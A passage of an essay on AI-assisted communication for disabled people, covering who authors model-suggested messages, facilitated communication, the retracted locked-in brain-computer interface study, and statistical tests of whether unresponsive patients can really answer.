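That figure measures how often the password works when the user wants it to, but privacy depends on how often the decoder starts by mistake. If it started by mistake in one of every 10,000 seconds, that would happen about six times in a 16-hour day. Once decoding has started, a password also can't separate a reply from a private thought. The user therefore needs an equally easy way to stop decoding and should see the text before anyone else does.

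A phone screen can also show words before they are sent. Weinberg's friends often read his screen as he typed, and the suggestions appeared in grey before he accepted them. Some people took them for his own words. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." Hiding the screen would have solved this but slowed the conversation, because his friends read along to answer sooner.

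### Authorship by approval

One view is that a message belongs to the person who approves it. People sign letters that their assistants wrote, and politicians answer for speeches that their staff wrote. Without the model's help, a slow typist may say nothing, which can also misrepresent them. For example, a man who can never type his joke in time may seem to have no sense of humour.

*Making my voice and owning its future* (Preece, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) is a good example. Jamie Preece has cerebral palsy, uses AAC and doesn't read. He and his co-authors combined sentences he had composed earlier with things he said in their discussions. His co-authors read each passage of about a hundred words aloud with him, and they rewrote it word by word until he was satisfied. Other people did much of the assembling, but the passages are plausibly his because he supplied the material and approved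 the final wording.

A quick tap on a suggested reply is much weaker approval. Suppose three words in a draft are wrong. Correcting them takes 18 seconds for a user who writes 10 words per minute and almost two minutes for one who writes 1.7. The faster user will probably correct them, while the slower one may accept the draft as it is, so the slower user's tap is weaker evidence of what they meant. People may also accept longer suggestions as they tire, which would weaken the evidence further.

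A noisy device can also record a user's "no" as a "yes" and so register an approval the user never gave. Even users who do choose a message may not feel that it is theirs. *I, Robot?* describes earlier research on the "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people often didn't feel that they owned AI-written text but still declared themselves its authors. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but personalising the model was not enough on its own.

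A user's approval counts only if they understand the draft, so the device should read it privately to anyone who can't read it on the screen. It shouldn't speak the message aloud until the user confirms it with a signal reliable enough for that purpose. The drafts should also differ in meaning, because three polite ways of accepting an invitation don't help someone who wants to decline. A quick way to say "none of these, please wait" would let the user keep their turn in the conversation while they type.

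A record of which words the user typed and which they accepted from the model would help if someone later questioned a message. The user should generally decide whether to show it to others. Frisch and colleagues warn that AI features can make people wrongly believe the AI controls the message. A label on every sentence could encourage them to dismiss what the user says. AAC users have good reason to worry about this because facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the typist's hand or arm, has already raised the question of who is writing.

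### Authorship by composition

Others hold that a message is fully the user's own only if the user chose its words. Preece, who has strong views on this, depended for 36 years on people who interpreted his speech and gestures and often changed his wording. If he called someone a bastard, a helper might report that Jamie didn't like him, "which is not the same thing". His device now has several pages of swear words and 21 ways to ask for tea. A language model that made his messages more polite would change his wording as the helpers did.

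Waller and colleagues designed GenieTalk to speed up typing without supplying new sentences. It predicts single words with an ordinary language model, but every longer suggestion comes from something the user has said before. The suggestions appear beside the letter the user is likely to type next, so the user doesn't have to search for them elsewhere on the screen.

GenieTalk lets users take part of an old sentence and finish it differently. If it offers "I went home last night in a taxi", selecting "night" copies the first five words, and the user can then add that the cat had brought home a bird. This suits the way people retell stories, keeping some parts and changing others for each listener. Annalu Waller, who has used GenieTalk on and off since 2019, says that when using it she felt for the first time that she was communicating with her own voice, "not with someone else's text".

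The evidence for GenieTalk is mostly her experience, and she and her co-authors say it still needs testing with users. GenieTalk also can't help much with a thought the user has never expressed. Reused sentences can be wrong for the occasion, as happened with Weinberg's model and his religion. Someone who has used a speech device for only a week also has few old sentences to reuse.

If users had to compose every word themselves, the slowest typists would say much less. But a program can let the user decide the content and still save effort on the wording. SpeakFaster does this to some extent by having users type initials and spell out keywords. Weinberg's app let him accept a suggestion up to any word and continue from there, which he considered essential to staying in control. It also had a button to switch suggestions off.

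To compose a message, users must also be able to enter any word, including names and slang that the model assigns a low probability. Frisch and colleagues suggest testing this with rare words, and reducing the model's influence when a user keeps correcting it. Users should be able to talk without adding to the archive, and to delete things from it. Otherwise they may censor themselves, as Weinberg did. They will need to change these settings as their lives change. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (2026) describes 22 months of redesigning a brain-implant interface with the one person who used it.

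The same person may want both kinds of authorship in one day. Picking a joke from a list carries little risk. But if a doctor asks whether the user agrees to an operation, the user should enter the "yes" or "no" and any conditions themselves. The model can help with the polite phrases around the answer, and the device should repeat the decision back to the user before speaking it aloud.

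## Interpreting people whose answers are hard to verify

A device that repeats a decision before speaking it relies on the user to object if the decision is wrong. Some people can't object, perhaps because they have no muscle they can control or can type only while someone else holds their arm. A helper or decoder can then supply the message without anyone noticing, even the helper.

### Facilitated communication

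In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports a disabled person's hand, wrist or arm while the person points to letters or types. Rosemary Crossley, an Australian educator, developed the method in Melbourne in the 1970s. Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University brought it to the United States around 1990, and it spread quickly among people who worked with autistic children and adults. People who had never spoken seemed to be writing fluent sentences using the method.

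Some of the messages accused relatives of sexual abuse, so courts needed to know who had written them. In one case in Maine, the speech pathologist Howard Shane showed a teenage girl a key and showed her facilitator, Janyce Boynton, a cup. Together they typed "cup". Boynton stopped using the method and later campaigned against it.

In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues published a larger test, with twelve autistic people and nine facilitators in New York State. Sometimes both partners saw the same picture, sometimes they saw different ones, and sometimes only the disabled person saw one. Nobody named a picture that their facilitator had not seen. When the pictures differed, the typed names matched the facilitator's picture. Most other controlled tests in the 1990s had the same result.

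The facilitators were generally sincere. The usual explanation is that they unknowingly guided the hand with small movements, as people do with a Ouija board. A facilitator's honest belief that the words come from the other person is therefore not evidence that they do.

The American Psychological Association resolved in 1994 that facilitated communication had no demonstrated scientific support. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association has called it "a discredited technique that should not be used" since 2018. The association also advises against the Rapid Prompting Method, in which the helper holds the letter board instead of the person's arm.

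Defenders reply that tests make people anxious, that naming pictures is hard for people with word-finding problems, and that some people who began with a facilitator now type without being touched. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Vikram Jaswal and colleagues, who tracked the eyes of nine autistic people as they pointed to letters on a board held by an assistant. The participants usually looked at a letter about half a second before they pointed to it. Critics answer that the assistant could still have given cues, and that the experiment did not test whether participants could convey something the assistant didn't know.

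Anxiety or word-finding problems could explain a blank or a wrong answer, but they don't explain why the wrong answer so often named the picture shown to the facilitator. People who now type without a facilitator should be judged on what they write that way. Their success doesn't show who wrote their own earlier facilitated messages, or who is writing when another person types with a facilitator.

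### Testing who is answering

Testing whether answers come from the person or the helper requires information that the person has and the helper lacks. A tester can show the person a picture while the helper is out of the room, then have the helper return and assist as usual. Showing the helper a different picture makes the test more informative, because a wrong answer that matches the helper's picture can suggest that it came from the helper. Whoever scores the answers should not know which pictures the person saw.

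Open-ended answers are hard to guess. Someone who guesses at random when identifying ten pictures from a set of 100 objects will get two or more right only 0.4% of the time. Yes-or-no answers are much easier to guess. If passing requires 14 right answers out of 20, someone guessing will pass 5.8% of the time, so about three of 50 patients who could not answer at all would pass.

That is too many if the answers might decide whether a patient stays on a ventilator. A stricter test could pass fewer than one guesser in a thousand. It should also pass most people who really are answering, which takes more questions when the machine often misreads their answers. Each test below would pass about nine in ten of these people.

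| Answers the machine reads correctly | Questions | Right answers needed | Guessers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 | 21 | 0.05% |
| 80% | 50 | 37 | 0.05% |
| 70% | 120 | 78 | 0.07% |

Twenty questions would not be enough for the person in the last row. The pass mark would have to be 18 correct answers so that no more than one guesser in a thousand passes, and this person would reach it only 4% of the time.

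The testers have to fix the number of questions and the pass mark in advance. If they repeat the 20-question test until the person scores at least 14, a guesser has a 26% chance of passing within five attempts. Half of the correct answers should be "yes" and half "no", so that a decoder stuck on "yes" scores no better than chance.

Passing the test questions shows that the person can answer, but a single answer to the serious question may still be misread. If the channel is right 70% of the time and there is no earlier evidence either way, "yes" has to lead "no" by six answers before it is 99% certain, which takes about 15 repetitions on average. The questioner should also reverse the wording, from "Do you want to continue?" to "Do you want to stop?", and ask again on another day. Some of the test questions should be about the decision itself, because a person who knows their own name may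 not understand what stopping a ventilator means.

Failing a test is weaker evidence than passing one, because the person may have been asleep or the device may not suit them. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* describes a sound-based device for yes-or-no answers that 17 of 18 healthy people could use. Of four people with advanced ALS, two controlled it perfectly and two did no better than chance. None of the three people with locked-in syndrome from a brainstem injury could control it.

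### The retracted study of locked-in patients

In the complete locked-in state, a person can't control any muscle, including those that move the eyes. *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) reported that four people in this state had answered yes-or-no questions. Sensors on the head used near-infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen, and software classified each response with a reported accuracy above 70%.

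The researchers also asked questions whose answers they did not know. According to a PLOS blog post, the patients' answers about their quality of life were overwhelmingly positive. The researchers urged caution about these answers, but Niels Birbaumer, the senior researcher, hoped the findings would lead more patients to choose to live on a ventilator when they needed one.

Spüler (2019), in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, reanalysed the published recordings. His program distinguished "yes" from "no" with an average accuracy of 49.4%, and did not do significantly better than chance on any of 42 days.

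Spüler also found an error in the original statistics. The researchers had averaged each sensor's readings over all the questions and sessions, then compared "yes" with "no" across the 20 measurement channels as if the channels were independent. But readings from the same head rise and fall together. If blood oxygen happens to be slightly higher during the "yes" questions, all 20 channels will show it, and the test will treat one coincidence as 20 independent results. To demonstrate this, he assigned the labels "yes" and "no" at random. The original method still produced a significant difference in all ten random versions.

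Spüler had reported his concerns in 2018, and two more people later supported them. The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, investigated. The DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019) reports that the researchers had not filmed all the examinations they said they had, had analysed individual patients' data only in summary form, and had left out a great deal of data without making this clear. The DFG barred Birbaumer from applying for its funding for five years and Ujwal Chaudhary for three.

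*PLOS Biology* retracted the paper in December 2019. Its notice, *Retraction* (2019), gives scientific misconduct as the reason and adds that the researchers stood by their data and conclusions and declined to sign. The editors also retracted the researchers' reply to Spüler in a second notice.

Birbaumer sued the DFG, and they settled in 2022, agreeing that the DFG had followed its rules. The sanctions ended in January 2023. The court made no final finding about misconduct, as DFG (2022) explains in rejecting reports that Birbaumer had been rehabilitated. The DFG never ruled on whether completely locked-in people can communicate this way. The evidence against the 2017 result is Spüler's reanalysis, which anyone with the published data can check.

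### One locked-in man who spelled with an implant

Chaudhary and Birbaumer also co-wrote a later report, *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022), about a man with ALS who could no longer use an eye tracker. With his family's consent, surgeons placed two 64-electrode arrays in the parts of his brain that control movement.

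For almost three months, the researchers tried and failed to decode his answers or imagined movements. They then let him hear his own brain activity as a tone that rose in pitch when selected neurons fired faster. He learned to hold the tone high for "yes" and low for "no". A synthetic voice read out groups of letters and then single letters, and he accepted or rejected each one.

Before he spelled, the researchers usually required him to match at least 80% of a set of target tones. Someone guessing would match at least 16 of 20 tones 0.6% of the time and, with about nine sets a day, would pass at least one set on roughly 5% of days. He passed on 107 of 135 days, which is strong evidence that he could control the tone.

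Controlling a tone doesn't prove that he wrote the sentences. On the first three days of spelling, he copied his own name and those of his wife and son. Random letters would spell a given four-letter name only about once in 457,000 attempts. On 44 of the 107 days, three observers judged what he spelled to be intelligible. He asked for a beer, for a head massage from his mother, and for his head to be higher when visitors came. He told his four-year-old son that he loved him.

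Such specific messages are very unlikely to come from random selections. A stricter check would be to play him a word through headphones, so that nobody else in the room hears it, and ask him to spell it. This check matters more if the software contains a language model, which could turn random letters into a fluent request.

The spelling was also slow, averaging about one character a minute in the intelligible messages, and on 63 days he tried to spell but produced nothing intelligible. The decoder needed manual adjustment during the day because the neurons' firing rates kept changing. His carers could act on a request about his pillow immediately and see whether he objected later, but a decision about his ventilator would need the repeated questions described above.

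Spüler noted that slower brain rhythms in some completely locked-in people could indicate impaired thinking or altered consciousness, and *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* makes a similar case for some people with end-stage ALS. But *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* reports that one person with ALS could still control a device based on flickering lights after becoming completely locked in, and used it to answer yes-or-no questions. The diagnosis alone therefore doesn't show whether someone can answer.

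### Unresponsive patients who controlled a tone

People with a recent brain injury may also understand more than they can show. *International study detects consciousness in unresponsive patients* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) describes a study in which 60 patients, or 25% of those who seemed unresponsive, repeatedly followed instructions such as imagining opening and closing a hand. Their responses could be detected only with brain scans or scalp electrodes. Doctors call this condition cognitive motor dissociation.

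Jan Claassen's group at Columbia University gave unresponsive patients a sound to control with their brain signals. Columbia University Irving Medical Center announced the results in October 2026 in *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice*. The group tested 41 intensive-care patients within days of their injuries, using the scalp electrodes that hospitals already use to monitor them. Through headphones, a recorded voice asked each patient to change the frequency of a beeping tone by trying to open and close their hands. A computer analysed their brain signals and changed the tone as they tried, and the voice praised them when they succeeded.

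Thirteen of the 41 patients could control the tone after a short training period, and they later recovered more often than the others (Lenz, *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken*, 2026). They included every patient in whom a separate examination had detected cognitive motor dissociation (Healthcare in Europe, *BCI could help comatose patients communicate*, 2026). That agreement makes luck an unlikely explanation for the group as a whole. If the test passed 5% of people with no control, only about two of the 41 would pass by chance. But two of the 13 could be such cases, so a family can't be certain that one patient's result reflects real control.

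None of these patients has held a conversation with the system. Following an instruction is easier to verify than answering a question, because the researchers know which way the tone should move. Claassen hopes patients will be able to report pain or hunger, but nobody else can know those answers for certain. The system would first have to pass a test using questions with known answers.

*Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* describes an apparently unresponsive patient who answered questions in a brain scanner by imagining playing tennis for "yes" and walking around the house for "no". The patient answered five of six questions about their life correctly. Random guessing would do at least as well 11% of the time, although the strength of the brain responses is also evidence.

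*Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026) describes a longer test. In it, 42 patients with brain injuries or locked-in syndrome trained with scalp electrodes, and those who did well enough went on to runs of 48 yes-or-no questions, which they answered by imagining one of two movements. Each question came twice, once with a true ending and once with a false one, such as the patient's own name and someone else's. A run took 8 to 11 minutes, so 120 questions would take less than half an hour.

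Many patients scored above 70%. A patient who guessed would have only a 0.3% chance of getting at least 34 out of 48 answers (71%) right in one run, but about a 2% chance of doing so at least once in eight runs. Another possible problem is that the brain may respond to a familiar name automatically. Testers could check for this by swapping the movements for "yes" and "no" halfway through, since only a deliberate answer would follow the new instruction.

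### Best interpretation instead of best interests

Many people will never pass such a test, and others still have to make decisions that affect them. The traditional legal standard for these decisions is the person's best interests. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention said in its General Comment No. 1 that the "best interpretation of will and preferences" must replace best interests when nobody can determine what an adult wants after significant efforts.

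Suppose a man with no reliable way to answer questions shares a noisy room. He always sought company before his injury, and his breathing slows when people talk near him. The best interpretation may be that he would rather stay, even though his doctor thinks he would sleep better alone and his best interests therefore seem to favour a move.

Critics object that the rule gives no guidance when the evidence conflicts. For example, a woman may have written years ago that she would refuse a feeding tube, but now seem content with one. The psychiatrist George Szmukler distinguishes a person's will (their lasting values) from their current preferences, and would generally give priority to the will. This approach gives a clear answer in some cases, but it could mean following an old document against the person's present wishes.

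Other critics, including Melvyn Freeman and colleagues in 2015, argue that the committee goes too far in rejecting all decisions made on someone's behalf, and that people in a severe mental health crisis could go without treatment they need. Some people with profound impairments since birth have never stated a wish that others could interpret. Many countries have kept the best-interests standard, which in England and Wales requires decision-makers to consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

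The most serious objection here is that an interpreter can mistake their own opinion for the other person's will, as facilitators did. A decision labelled as the person's own is also harder to challenge than one a doctor openly made for them. Still, the rule has a practical advantage, because a claim about what someone wants can be tested against what they have said and done. Without such evidence, calling the decision someone else's judgment is more honest than presenting it as an interpretation.

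### Could an AI system help to interpret?

Relatives are not especially accurate at interpreting what a patient wants. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which people predicted which treatments a patient would choose, and 68% of the predictions were right. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed that a language model trained on a person's own writing and records might do better. Its designers could test it by leaving some of the person's past decisions out of the training data and checking whether it predicts them.

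A good score would show that the model accurately represents the person as they were before their illness or injury, but people often change their minds afterward. In a survey published in 2011, 47 of 65 people with long-term locked-in syndrome described themselves as happy. A model trained on what they wrote when healthy might have predicted that they would not want to live that way. That prediction would be a prior, like the coffee robot's habits, and a person who can't send a signal can't correct it.

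An AI system might be more useful for gathering new evidence. Carers could put the man in the quiet room on some days and in the shared room on others, in random order. A program could then rate his facial expressions and breathing from recordings that don't reveal which room he was in. This would keep the carers' hopes from influencing the ratings, but the program could still make errors, and it may misread his face if it was trained on other people's. Relatives who know what his expressions usually mean could rate the same recordings separately.

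If a model estimates a 70% chance that a patient would refuse an operation, it should report that figure and the letters or recordings it is based on. It should not play "I don't want the operation" in a copy of the patient's voice, because the family would hear a refusal that the patient never gave.
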